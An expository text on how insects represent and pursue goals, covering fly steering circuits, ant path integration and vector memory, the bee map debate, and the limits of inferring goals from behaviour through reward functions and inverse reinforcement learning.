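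Mussells Pires and colleagues glued each fly in place above a floating ball, which the fly turned by walking. A vertical blue bar on a surrounding screen moved as the fly turned but never got closer, like a distant landmark. Hungry flies in this set-up often choose a direction relative to the bar and keep to it for hundreds of body lengths. The direction differs from fly to fly and seems arbitrary. Meanwhile, a microscope recorded activity in the EPG or FC2 cells, which contained a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active.

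While a fly was holding its course, the researchers made the bar jump 90° to one side and kept it still for two seconds. To the fly, this looked as though its own body had been turned. If the fly then steered back to its old heading, its goal had presumably stayed the same, so a heading signal should have moved during the jump and a goal signal should not. In 14 trials from five flies, the EPG bump moved by about 90° on average. In 17 trials from seven other flies, the FC2 bump showed no measurable movement on average.

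These trials are only 7% of the total. The researchers required the fly to be walking a straight course before the jump and to return to within 30° of it afterwards, and they also applied two checks on the bar and the signal. When they dropped the two requirements about the fly's behaviour, they could use 59% of trials, and the results were generally the same. The FC2 bump moved quickly at other times, so it was not simply too slow to follow the bar.

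### Setting the angle by hand

A signal can follow a fly's goal without affecting its steering. To test whether FC2 cells affect steering, Mussells Pires and colleagues gave them a light-sensitive protein and used a laser to activate them at one of two places in the fan-shaped body, about half its width apart. Since the full width covers 360°, the flies should have switched between two nearly opposite headings. In 16 flies, the average headings for the two places differed by 166°, compared with about 173° expected from the laser's exact positions. Ten flies without the protein did not show the predicted switch.

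When the laser came on, the flies settled on a heading, and they tended to take longer to reach it when they started further from it. If the laser had only made them turn right, they would have kept circling. The heading they settled on when the laser was aimed at a given place also differed between flies, as expected if each fly's compass has its own zero point.

The researchers then recorded the voltage and firing of individual PFL3 cells as flies walked. Each cell's voltage varied with heading as a cosine curve. The goal had little effect on the voltage but strongly affected how often the cell fired. Cells projecting to the left responded most strongly to heading when the goal was about 50° to 70° to the left of the cell's preferred heading, and cells projecting to the right did so when the goal was about as far to the right. Westeinde and colleagues independently found the same pattern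 and concluded that the nonlinearity arises when a neuron converts voltage into firing.

The model of Mussells Pires and colleagues, which has five fitted parameters, accounted for 95% of the variation in the averaged PFL3 responses but only about 30% of the moment-to-moment variation in single cells. They attribute the lower figure mostly to the randomness of firing. Activating the PFL3 outputs on one side made flies turn to that side, although this failed in 8% of trials. Activating PFL1 cells, which have a similar shape but different connections, did not make flies turn this way.

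Researchers used a memory task to test whether flies need the circuit. Air blew from a fixed direction for 30 seconds, and the flies turned to face it. After the air stopped, the researchers made the bar jump 180°, so that a fly that kept walking straight would be going the wrong way. Normal flies usually turned back to the direction the wind had come from. Flies with silenced EPG cells could still face the wind while it blew, but did not return to its direction afterwards.

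Silencing PFL3 cells had a smaller effect. The available genetic tools reached only about 10 of the 24 cells, and flies with these cells silenced managed between 0.55 and 1.33 fewer of the six wind directions than their controls. The model predicted a drop of about this size. But the result was clear with only one of the silencing methods, and silencing all the PFL3 cells would be a much stronger test.

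### Facing the wrong way

Under the sine rule, a fly facing away from its goal should barely turn. Westeinde and colleagues tested this by making the bar jump by 90° or 180° once a minute. Flies facing away from their goal turned fast, and they turned no more slowly after 180° jumps than after 90° jumps. PFL3 cells alone could not explain this.

PFL2 cells receive almost the same inputs as PFL3 cells, but with the heading shifted by 180°. Setting *s* = 180° in the formula for *R* gives a PFL2 total of *N*[1 − cos(*g* − *h*)], which is zero when the fly faces the goal and largest when it faces directly away. The totals below use the squaring rule with a PFL3 shift of 67.5° and omit the factor *N*.

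| Goal lies to the right by | Right PFL3 | Left PFL3 | Right minus left | PFL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 45° | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 90° | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 135° | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 180° | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 2.0 |

In imaging of 33 flies, the PFL2 bump was smallest when the fly faced its goal and largest when it faced away, matching the last column. When Westeinde and colleagues activated the cells artificially, flies turned, but often in an unpredictable direction. Flies that had been walking forward stepped backwards.

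Each PFL2 cell sends its output to both sides of the brain, so it cannot set the direction of a turn. It can still strengthen a turn, because PFL2 and PFL3 signals meet at a pair of cells called DNa03, one on each side, which respond nonlinearly in the researchers' model. Suppose the DNa03 cells square their input, and PFL3 cells supply an input of 2 on the right and 1 on the left. The outputs are then 4 and 1, a difference of 3. If PFL2 cells add 4 to both sides, the inputs become 6 and 5 and the outputs 36 and 25, a difference of 11.

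This arrangement lets the fly correct large errors strongly and small ones gently, which makes overshooting less likely. In the model of Westeinde and colleagues, PFL3 cells acting alone steer without overshooting or responding sluggishly only if the strength of their inputs stays within a narrow range. The pathway through DNa03 widens that range.

Two parts of this account are less certain. Westeinde and colleagues had no genetic line that marked PFL3 cells alone, so they imaged PFL2 and PFL3 cells together and inferred from the pattern of activity that PFL3 signals dominated. PFL2 cells may not be the only way to produce stronger turns at larger errors. *Scanning and active sampling behaviours emerge from conserved insect neural circuits* left them out of its model and tuned the two steering groups to 135° either side of the goal, as in some cells of monarch butterflies. Its simulated insect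 still made larger corrections when it was further off course.

### Is the FC2 signal a goal?

The signal in FC2 cells can reasonably be called a goal signal because it stays the same when the fly's heading changes, and because the fly walks in a new direction when experimenters set the signal to a new angle. FC2 cells therefore don't merely encode where the fly is facing or trigger a turn to one side.

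But a thermostat's dial also passes both tests. Its setting stays the same as the room cools, and turning it changes what the heating does. Westeinde and colleagues compare the circuit to a servomechanism, a device that holds something at a set angle. On this deflationary reading, the FC2 signal is a steering **set point**, the reference value in a feedback loop. It represents only the heading, not what lies in that direction or why the fly should go there. In the experiments with the bar, there was no destination for the fly to reach.

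Mussells Pires and colleagues also used "goal" in a modest sense. They generally took a fly's goal angle to be its average heading during a straight stretch of walking. The FC2 bump therefore matches the heading that a fly keeps and returns to. This is a real discovery about the brain, but it doesn't show that the fly is pursuing anything.

The other side can use Okasha's simple account of representation to reply that the FC2 bump could be the inner state that represents the goal, and the EPG bump the one that represents the actual state, with the PFL3 cells comparing the two. The represented outcome would then be "facing this way", which is minimal but still an outcome. Someone who thinks a thermostat has no goal will conclude that Okasha's account is too permissive.

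Unlike a thermostat, which needs someone to set its target, flies can set their own goal direction from experience. In *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026) found that flies repeatedly left a simulated band of vinegar odour and made directed returns to its edge. *Olfactory navigation in arthropods* (Steele, Lanz and Nagel, 2023) had instead described walking flies as searching in no particular direction once they lose an odour. While the flies were outside the band, the FC2 signal pointed back towards the edge. Flies also adjusted their return direction to bands lying at different angles to the wind, and for tilted bands they became more efficient over the first few trips.

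Even so, the flies seem to have stored a direction, not a place. When Siliciano and colleagues removed the odour while a fly was outside the band, the fly kept walking in its usual return direction, sometimes for hundreds of millimetres past where the edge should have been. A fly that represented the edge as a place to reach should have stopped and searched nearby. The displaced desert ant makes a similar mistake at its nest, although it also stores a distance.

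It is also unclear whether the FC2 cells store the goal or only pass it on. Mussells Pires and colleagues sometimes saw the bump drift while the fly's longer-term course appeared unchanged, and they suggest that the goal may be stored in the strength of the synapses onto FC2 cells. Westeinde and colleagues count dozens of other cell types in the fan-shaped body that have a suitable shape for carrying a goal.

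The signal also doesn't always control what the fly does. Flies did not correct for many of the bar's jumps, and Westeinde and colleagues suggest that the brain can strengthen or weaken goal-directed steering. Further along the pathway, a steering neuron called DNa02 combines PFL3 signals with signals prompted directly by odour and temperature, according to *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*. A fly could therefore hold one goal angle while turning towards something else.

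To show that the signal stands for an outcome, an experimenter would have to change what the fly can expect to find in that direction and check whether the FC2 angle changes before the fly goes there. The 2024 experiments did not test this, so they support calling the signal a "goal angle" much better than calling it a "goal". The PFL3 comparison works the same way whether the angle comes from a remembered wind, the edge of an odour or a laser.

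## How insects work out and remember where to go

A steering circuit can turn an insect towards a goal angle, but the angle has to come from elsewhere. On the way home, it comes from path integration, which adds up the insect's own movements.

### Adding up a journey

We can treat each step as a vector, an arrow with a length and a direction. Laid end to end, the steps lead from the nest to the insect's current position, and reversing the total gives the **home vector**. If step *i* has length *d*ᵢ and compass bearing *h*ᵢ, measured clockwise from north, then home lies

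Σ *d*ᵢ sin *h*ᵢ to the west and Σ *d*ᵢ cos *h*ᵢ to the south.

Suppose an ant walks 30 m north and then 40 m east. Its home vector is 40 m west and 30 m south, which is √(40² + 30²) = 50 m on a bearing of about 233°. Before the ant heads home, an experimenter carries it 20 m south in a dark tube, where it neither walks nor sees the ground move. It therefore starts 40 m east and 10 m north of the nest. It still runs 40 m west and 30 m south, so it stops 20 m south of the nest. Whatever route the ant took on the way out, it misses the nest by the distance and in the direction that it was carried.

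According to Voegeli and colleagues, *Cataglyphis* works out its direction from the sky, the wind and the earth's magnetic field, and measures distance by its steps and by the movement of the ground across its eyes. Müller and Wehner manipulated ants' outbound routes and found that the ants only approximate the vector summation a human navigator would perform.

### Moving the ant

Experimenters have carried out the displacement in the worked example many times. *The balbyter ant Camponotus fulvopilosus combines several navigational strategies to support homing* describes ants that were feeding only 125 cm from their nest when researchers moved ten of them 50 cm to the left and 14 the same distance to the right. The real nest now lay about 22° away from the direction of the home vector. On average, each group set off within about 7° of the vector's direction, towards a spot with no nest. The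 ants moved left ran an average of 48 cm this way, and those moved right ran 65 cm, before curving towards the real nest.

Species differ in how much they rely on the vector. A displaced *Cataglyphis fortis* runs the vector's full length before searching, while the Australian desert ant *Melophorus bagoti* runs only about half. Another Australian ant, *Myrmecia croslandi*, ignores the vector when released within 10 to 15 m of its nest and heads straight home, probably using remembered views. When released 100 m away in a place with few landmarks, it follows the vector.

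The vector also affects which other cues an ant will use. Buehlmann, Hansson and Knaden, in *Flexible weighing of olfactory and vector information in the desert ant*, report that homing ants respond to nest smell only when their path integrator indicates that they are close to home. Homing ants often pass through the smell of other colonies' nests and can't tell it from that of their own, so an ant that followed every nest smell would often end up at the wrong nest. This helps explain why the displaced ant runs past all the signs of home at its own entrance.

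If an ant reaches the end of its home vector without finding its nest, it searches in loops, most densely at the point where its path integrator reads zero, according to *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants* (2006). Errors accumulate with distance, and ants returning from further away search a wider area, according to *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants*.

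The models "reach the nest" and "run off the vector, then search" make different predictions only if something moves the ant. "Reach the nest" then predicts well only if the ant can recognise its surroundings, and even then the balbyter ants ran the wrong way for the first half metre. A model that allows only one source of direction will also fail, because desert ants of several species take an intermediate course when the vector and the surrounding scene point in different directions, as *Ants' navigation in an unfamiliar environment is influenced by their experience* describes.

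### A circuit that could hold a home vector

An ant's brain has to store the home vector while the ant walks. In *An anatomically constrained model for path integration in the bee brain*, Stone, Webb and colleagues (2017) proposed a circuit that could do this. They found that neurons signalling direction and neurons signalling speed converge in the bee's central complex, and identified cells there that might add up the signals.

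In their model, each of these **integrator cells** belongs to one compass direction. It charges up with the insect's speed, but the direction cell for its own direction inhibits it. *A decentralised neural model explaining optimal integration of navigational strategies in insects* gives the rule for each time step as

new charge = old charge + 0.0025 × (speed signal − direction signal − 0.1),

where the final 0.1 makes the charge leak away slowly. A cell therefore gains most when the insect travels in the opposite direction to the cell's own.

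An idealised version shows why this produces a home vector. Let a step of length *d* on bearing *h* change the charge of the cell with direction *x* by −*d* cos(*h* − *x*). For the ant that walked 30 m north and 40 m east, the charges in metres, relative to their starting level, are:

| Cell's direction | After 30 m north | After a further 40 m east |
|---|---|---|
| North | −30 | −30 |
| North-east | −21 | −49 |
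| East | 0 | −40 |
| South-east | 21 | −7 |
| South | 30 | 30 |
| South-west | 21 | 49 |
| West | 0 | 40 |
| North-west | −21 | 7 |

The last column follows the curve 50 cos(*x* − 233°). The curve's height gives the distance home and the position of its peak gives the direction, so the cells hold the home vector as a bump of activity. The rule is local because each cell uses only the speed and direction signals that reach it. If the ant walks 50 m on a bearing of 233°, every charge returns to zero.

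Steering cells then compare the bump with the current heading, much as the fly's PFL3 cells do. When the bump has flattened out, the left and right steering signals balance and the simulated insect turns at random. If it drifts away from where the nest should be, it builds up a new, short home vector, so it searches around that place without a separate instruction to do so.

The full model has two sets of eight integrator cells. Their speed signals come from neurons tuned to movement 45° to the left and right of straight ahead. Together, these signals capture sideways movement, which matters because bees, wasps and ants do not always move in the direction they are facing.

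The case for the model rests on the anatomy of the insect brain, which is weaker evidence than recordings of the integrator cells adding up an insect's movements. Stone and colleagues proposed these cells on anatomical grounds. Hulse and colleagues later compared models of path integration with the fly's wiring and concluded that the fan-shaped body could in principle compute arbitrary vectors.

### Returning to food

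The home vector disappears as the ant walks home, yet ants return directly to food they found days earlier. In *A Neurocomputational Model of Goal-Directed Navigation in Insect-Inspired Artificial Agents*, Goldschmidt, Manoonpong and Dasgupta (2017) simulated one way an insect could learn where the food is. When the simulated insect finds food, a reward signal changes a set of synapses until they store its current position relative to the nest, called the food vector. On a later trip, a cell that signals the motivation to forage activates these synapses to recall the food vector. The insect then steers by the sum of the food vector and its current home vector.

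That sum corrects for detours. If the food is 30 m north and 40 m east of the nest, and an obstacle first forces the insect 20 m east, its home vector is 20 m west. Adding the two gives 30 m north and 20 m east, which is the way to the food from the insect's new position.

Le Moël, Stone and colleagues added one memory neuron for each food site to Stone's circuit and got the same result (*The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation*, 2019). When the insect is at the food, the neuron's inhibitory synapses take on strengths that match the activity of the integrator cells, which stores the current home vector. When the neuron is active later, it subtracts this stored vector from the current home vector. At the nest the current vector is zero, so the difference points to the food, and the circuit that normally steers the insect home takes it there. At the food the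 two vectors cancel and the insect searches.

Switching memories also produces shortcuts. If the insect is at feeder A and the memory for feeder B becomes active, the subtraction gives the direct line from A to B, although the insect has never walked it. In Voegeli and colleagues' experiment, desert ants learned to visit two feeders in separate channels, 4.5 m and 5.7 m from the nest and 45° apart. The channel walls hid everything but a strip of sky. The researchers then removed both feeders and let each ant run from the site of feeder A into a new channel that ran past the site of feeder B, 4.1 m away. Of 60 ants, 40 made their first U-turn on the side where B had been. Random turning would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1.3% of the time. Among ants that had known only feeder A, eight turned on one side and nine on the other.

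The ants' mistakes are even better evidence that the ants were using vectors. Seeing only a narrow strip of sky distorts an ant's compass by an amount that depends on the time of day, so the researchers could predict where each ant would search for feeder B. The predicted distances ranged from 2.3 m to 5.7 m. The ants' searches peaked closer to the predicted positions than to the feeder's real position.

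Another result is hard to explain if ants are only trying to get home efficiently. In earlier experiments that Voegeli and colleagues describe, researchers repeatedly moved ants from the food to a release site from which they could reach the nest only by a curved route. Even after dozens of trips, the ants never learned the direct way home from the release site. They shifted their home vector by some angle and their next food vector by the same angle. We would expect this if ants use a single stored vector for both directions, reversing it as needed.

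These experiments support the idea that ants store several vectors and switch between them, but do not show which cells store them. Le Moël and colleagues call their extension of the circuit hypothetical. *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee* reports that bumblebees have neurons of the right shape, 15 to 20 in each half of the brain, which would limit how many vectors a bee could store. It is also unclear how an ant chooses between vectors. Voegeli and colleagues suggest that each vector has a weight, and that the weight for feeder A falls as the search there fails until the vector for B takes over, which would be one way for a transient goal to end.

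### Turning good and bad into a direction

From what an insect has learned, its mushroom bodies can signal that a view is familiar or that a smell is good, but not which way to turn. *A unified mechanism for innate and learned visual landmark guidance* (Goulard, Buehlmann and colleagues, 2021) models how an insect could get a direction from such a signal by moving around.

Their simulated insect walks with random wobbles near a single landmark. A good signal changes the connections between its compass cells and its steering cells to favour its current heading, and a bad signal changes them to favour other headings. In a simplified version, the insect keeps a running total of arrows, each pointing along the insect's heading at the time and multiplied by the signal. If facing east brings +1 and facing north brings −1, the total is one arrow east and one arrow south, so the insect heads south-east,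 even if it has never faced that way before.

The good signal can come from an innate attraction to the landmark or from a remembered view. This could explain why real ants that had learned to find a feeder to one side of a landmark went back to heading for the landmark itself after damage to one mushroom body. In the model, the damage removes the learned signal and leaves the innate one.

Goulard and colleagues tested the idea only in simulation, using a very simple visual system not based on biology. They placed the memory in the connections from compass cells to steering cells, whereas the 2024 fly experiments found a goal signal in FC2 cells. The principle could still hold if the memory is stored elsewhere. It implies that an insect can acquire a goal direction without storing anything about what made that direction good.

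### Flies at the edge of an odour

The flies that Siliciano and colleagues studied also had to find a direction using a signal that didn't indicate one. They walked on a ball in darkness, facing a stream of air that carried vinegar odour whenever their virtual position was inside a band, usually 50 mm wide. The air stream was their only external cue to direction. They stayed inside the band for about 5 seconds at a time and usually left by the edge where they had entered, crossing to the far edge on fewer than 4% of visits.

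To check whether the flies found the edge again by chance, the researchers built artificial paths by shuffling the flies' own runs and turns. These paths often returned to the band but were much longer than the real ones. When the researchers added the flies' usual tendency to walk upwind, artificial paths beside tilted bands often failed to return.

Siliciano and colleagues propose that a fly stores its heading relative to the wind each time it crosses the edge of a band. Their model has one memory for entering and one for leaving, and each crossing mixes the current heading into the matching memory. Without the entry memory, simulated flies tracked bands at every angle much less efficiently. The exit memory mattered less, because simulated flies could still track a band with an exit memory that never changed.

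A stronger test used an odour band with a bend in it. The two halves tilted in opposite directions, so flies needed a heading about 90° from the one that had worked in the first half to re-enter the second. Most flies kept to the old heading and rarely found the odour again. The researchers then gave other flies a single training session between the two halves, in which odour arrived when they happened to walk in the new direction. These flies tracked the second half significantly better. Training in the old direction had no effect, so extra odour alone cannot explain the improvement. When the researchers replayed an earlier sequence of odour pulses regardless of what the fly was doing, its preferred return direction soon faded.

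Flies with silenced compass cells wandered off upwind, and silencing FC2 cells also impaired tracking. In recordings from six flies, the FC2 signal followed the fly's heading inside the odour and as the fly left, then swung round to point back at the edge several seconds before the fly turned. This timing makes the signal hard to explain as a by-product of turning. Flies show a similar delay before turning when experimenters set the FC2 angle with a laser.

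Siliciano and colleagues suggest that the fly stores the memory in the strength of synapses in the fan-shaped body, between cells that respond to odour and cells arranged by direction, but they did not observe those synapses changing. They also found no sign of the exit direction in FC2 cells. Other cells may carry it, or flies may have no exit memory and simply walk upwind whenever odour suppresses the return goal.

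A remembered direction is useful only while the odour keeps a steady shape. Siliciano and colleagues therefore replayed a recording of a natural plume, the drifting trail of odour from a source. Ten of 12 flies came within 50 mm of the source. Far downwind, where the odour arrived in scattered wisps, past entries into the plume were little help in predicting the next one. Closer to the source, the plume formed a coherent ribbon, and memory helped simulated flies return to it more efficiently.

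### Do bees have a map?

An insect with a map could recognise where it was and work out a new route home even if its home vector was wrong. The goal "reach the nest" would then predict its behaviour much better than it predicts the displaced ant's. *Unpacking the navigation toolbox* requires a **cognitive map** to represent, at minimum, several places in a single coordinate system, so that the animal can compute a path between any two points. A **vector map** would fall short of this standard because it has several fixed points and the vectors between them, but no shared coordinate system for the whole space.

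The best evidence for a map comes from honeybees. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* describes experiments in which researchers caught bees leaving a feeder, carried them in a dark box to another part of the area they knew, and tracked them by radar. The bees first flew the vector that would have taken them home from the feeder. After searching, they flew straight for several hundred metres, either to the hive or to the feeder and then the hive, though they could see neither from where they started. *Navigation outside of the box* adds that bees take shortcuts between a feeder they know and a place they have learned about only from another bee's waggle dance, which signals the direction and distance of food.

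Voegeli and colleagues think that ants, at least, can navigate without a map. Their experiment shows that vectors alone can produce a new shortcut, which researchers had long treated as the sign that an animal has a map. Remembered views can also guide an insect home from places it has never visited, because the scene on the horizon changes little over short distances. The insect only has to turn until what it sees best matches a stored view.

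An experiment that slowed bees' internal clocks addresses part of this reply. Bees must allow for the time of day when they use the sun as a compass, and six hours of anaesthetic slows their clocks. *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* reports that treated bees flew the first leg in the wrong direction, to the east, but still got home just as well as untreated ones. If they had learned to link each part of the landscape with a sun-compass direction home, they should have gone wrong again on the final leg. The skyline in the test area also rose no more than 2° above the horizon, so the bees had little to match.

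The clock experiment is strong evidence that the bees did not use the sun compass on the final leg, but it does not rule out view matching, which does not depend on the sun. Cheung and colleagues replied in 2014 that there was still no convincing evidence for a map. The flat skyline weakens the view-matching explanation without excluding it, since bees can also see patterns on the ground. The return by way of the feeder is perhaps the hardest result for Cheung and colleagues to explain, although a bee that knew the route between hive and feeder might have come across a familiar part of it.

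Voegeli and colleagues describe a more direct test, in which researchers would train an insect to visit two feeders, each with its own conspicuous surroundings, then carry it from the nest to feeder A with its home vector at zero. An insect that knew where B was relative to A could go straight there, whereas one that only recalled its stored vector from the nest to B would follow that vector's direction from A and miss B. Nobody has run this test under well-controlled conditions in ants or bees, and in preliminary trials, *Cataglyphis fortis* ants showed no sign of being able to go straight from A to B.

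## Goals as reward functions, and the wasp in the trap

In the models so far, a goal is something to reach or keep, such as a heading, a nest or a balance of nutrients. But an animal may also want as much of something as it can get, and it may have to give up some of one thing to get another. A **reward function** can represent both by giving a number to each state or action. The agent's goal is then to accumulate the highest total it can.

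### States, actions and totals

A reward function is normally part of a larger model called a **Markov decision process**. The modeller lists the possible states and actions, and for each state *s* and action *a* gives the probability *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that the next state will be *s*′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the present state and action but not on earlier ones. The reward function *R*(*s*, *a*) gives the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. Many models also include a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, and multiply a reward that arrives after *n* steps by *γⁿ*, so later rewards count for less.

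An **optimal policy** is one that gives the highest expected total from every state. If *V*(*s*) is the best total an agent can expect from state *s*, then

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of [*R*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* Σ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′)],

where the sum runs over all possible next states. The best action is the one that maximises the reward now plus the discounted value of wherever it leads.

Suppose an ant can reach a crumb with a reward of 2 in one step, or a dead beetle with a reward of 5 in four steps. With *γ* = 0.9, the crumb's discounted value is 1.8 and the beetle's is about 3.3, so the ant should go for the beetle. With *γ* = 0.5, the values are 1 and about 0.3, so it should go for the crumb. The optimal policy changes even though the reward function stays the same.

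The choice of states matters just as much. We can write "reach the nest" as a reward function that gives 1 at the nest and 0 everywhere else. If the state is the ant's location, the desert ant that was moved to its own nest entrance has no reason to run away. If the state is the length of its home vector, and the ant is rewarded when that length reaches zero, running away is optimal.

### Working backwards from behaviour

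Reinforcement learning is a way to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible when the rewards are given. **Inverse reinforcement learning** infers the rewards from an agent's behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines the task as finding the reward function that best explains a record of the agent's states and actions, given a Markov decision process without its reward function.

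Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they had two reasons for studying it. They thought reinforcement learning might be a model of how humans and animals learn, and they wanted to give artificial agents a reward function that would make them behave well.

The observer usually has to restrict the possible rewards, for example to weighted sums of features such as sugar eaten and distance flown. One method then looks for weights whose best policy would match the animal's average for each feature. But *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that a reward of zero for everything also explains any behaviour, since it makes every policy equally good.

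### What a worm prefers

In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) applied the method to the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which, like insects, has a small nervous system. On a surface that is warmer at one end, a worm raised with food at 20°C moves towards that temperature, while a worm kept at 20°C without food moves away from it.

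The researchers put 80 to 150 worms at a time on plates with one of three temperature gradients and tracked them for an hour. They described each worm's state by its temperature and how fast that temperature was changing. They left out its position, because a worm cannot tell where it is on the plate.

Their model assumes that a worm tends to carry on in the direction it is going, and that departing from this has a cost. The optimal policy is then

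π(*s*′ | *s*) ∝ *p*(*s*′ | *s*) exp[*v*(*s*′)],

where *p* is the probability that the worm would move from *s* to *s*′ without steering, and *v*(*s*′) is the future reward it can expect from *s*′, minus the cost of steering. If a worm without steering would enter two states equally often, and one has a value higher by 1, a steering worm will enter that one about 2.7 times as often. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the values that made the recorded movements most probable, and calculated the rewards from them.

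For fed worms, the most desirable state was a steady 20°C. They favoured warming below that temperature and cooling above it, and they tended to move along lines of constant temperature. For starved worms, 20°C was less desirable than the temperatures around it, and the rate of temperature change seemed not to matter. In another group of worms, the researchers destroyed the AFD neurons, which signal changes in temperature. These worms moved towards the cold, and the rate of change no longer affected their behaviour. The method therefore seems to detect something real about how worms steer.

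Yamaguchi and colleagues assumed from the start that worms pursue rewards, so their analysis does not show that worms do. They tested their main results against 1,000 shuffled data sets, which represented worms moving at random, but not against worms following a rule with no reward in it. To get stable estimates, they also had to assume that similar states have similar values. They themselves describe the fed worms as using proportional-derivative control, in which the correction depends on the error and on how fast the error is changing. This is a feedback loop with a reference value of 20°C.

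Brain recordings can provide a separate check. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) inferred rewards from mice's spontaneous behaviour and compared them with dopamine measurements. The correlation was around 0.3, so one accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the other.

### Twenty candidate goals for a fly

Researchers can also choose the reward function first and test whether it produces the observed behaviour. Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) did this with fruit flies in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*. Their data came from an earlier experiment in which flies with their heads fixed in place walked on a ball in darkness, with no task or reward. In one brain region, the difference in activity between the left and right sides weakly predicted which way a fly would turn 8 to 15 seconds later.

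Kutscher and colleagues trained simulated flies with realistic bodies. Ten times a second, each fly chose one of seven actions: going forward, turning gently or sharply to either side, stopping or grooming. The researchers tried 20 methods of rewarding exploration, none of which rewarded finding food. Some methods rewarded a fly for meeting things it could not predict, others for varied experience, and others for having control over what it sensed.

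A method called DIAYN ("Diversity is All You Need") gave the best match to both the flies' turning and their brain activity. An agent trained this way learns several distinct styles of behaviour. It gets more reward when its actions are varied and when its sensations make it easier to tell which style it is using. The styles differed in their turning much as individual flies do.

Average behaviour could not single out this objective, because some of the others also matched the flies' average turning bias, though they did not reproduce the brain signal that predicted turns. Even with the brain data, the study shows only that DIAYN did best among 20 candidates. Kutscher and colleagues also suggest that the differences between flies help the population as a whole to explore more widely. If so, wider exploration would be a goal of the population, and no individual fly would need to have it.

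### Any behaviour fits some reward

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has shown that it means little for behaviour to fit a reward function, because any behaviour fits one. He was replying to the argument that a superintelligent AI would have to be consistent enough for us to model it as maximising a utility function, which plays the same role here as a reward function. We can model any system this way by giving a reward of 1 when it does exactly what it actually does, and 0 when it does anything else. A stone lying on a path, for example, would get the full reward for lying there.

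*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* sets out Shah's argument that maximising some utility function does not show that a system is goal-directed, because any behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* found that critics had disputed Shah's conclusions about AI, but not his claim that utility functions are too broad to represent goals.

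The construction is also a problem for Ross's view that insects are model economic agents because their choices are consistent. Suppose a bee prefers clover to thyme in the morning and thyme to clover in the afternoon. If the reward function can depend on the bee's whole history, morning clover and afternoon clover are different options, and its choices are consistent. A biologist therefore has to decide which differences between options matter before testing for consistency. Richard Ngo similarly argues (see the literature review) that tests of coherence have real-world content only if we limit preferences to what people consider relevant.

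Observing an animal in more situations can rule out some reward functions. If a bee always chooses the left of two feeders, and only that one contains sugar, its reward could come from the sugar or from going left. Swapping the feeders shows which. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, report that observing an animal in a wide enough range of environments removes this kind of ambiguity, but only if the animal chooses optimally. Even then, observation can't reveal whether every reward has been doubled or had a constant added, because neither changes which policy is best.

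### The bee that hates sugar

Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer can infer about an agent that may be irrational. They were concerned with AI systems that learn what people want by watching them, but their argument applies equally to a bee. They represented an agent by a reward function *R* and a **planner** *p*, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, *p*(*R*) = π.

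Suppose a bee chooses between a feeder with 10 units of sugar and one with 2. One explanation is that its reward is the amount of sugar and its planner picks the highest reward. Another is that it hates sugar, so the feeders are worth −10 and −2, and its planner picks the lowest reward. Both explanations predict that the bee will choose the feeder with 10 units.

This works for any planner and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*), so that −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). The pairs (*p*, *R*) and (−*p*, −*R*) therefore produce the same behaviour in every environment, and an experimenter can't tell them apart by moving the feeders.

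Some planner-reward pairs also explain nothing. One combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that ignores rewards and always outputs the observed policy. Another uses Shah's construction, which gives a reward of 1 for each action the agent actually takes and has a planner that picks the highest immediate reward. *Every* reward function is compatible with every policy, because the observer can combine it with the planner that ignores rewards.

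### Penalising complicated explanations

The usual reply is to prefer simple explanations. A reward function that lists every movement a bee makes is as complicated as the behaviour it is supposed to explain, whereas "sugar is good" is short. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* argues that the test should be whether maximising a utility function is the best and simplest explanation. Dennett similarly requires the intentional stance to predict better or more efficiently than a mechanical account. This excludes the stone, whose behaviour already has a simple mechanical explanation.

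Preferring the simpler explanation does not rule out the bee that hates sugar. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by **Kolmogorov complexity**, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Turning *p* and *R* into −*p* and −*R* adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so the two explanations are almost equally simple.

The pairs that explain nothing are also always close to the simplest possible. A program that contains a planner and a reward function needs only a few extra instructions to produce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. These empty pairs can't be much more complex than the policy either, because a program that contains the policy can produce them with a few extra instructions.

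This proof depends on the programming language. A language could be designed in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol and all the others are very long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring the basic operations, such as negating a reward, to have short programs. They also conjecture that for humans the sensible explanation is much more complex than the empty ones, because it has to include the exact size of every human bias. Their evidence concerns human psychology, and an insect's planner might be much simpler. Even so, the sensible explanation of an insect could be only slightly simpler than the empty ones at best.

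Simplicity is still useful for predicting behaviour. "Fly to the sweetest feeder" is a much better summary of a bee's behaviour than a list of 10,000 movements, and it also applies to feeders the bee has not visited yet. But we can't use simplicity to work out how much of that behaviour comes from what the bee wants and how much from the way it plans.

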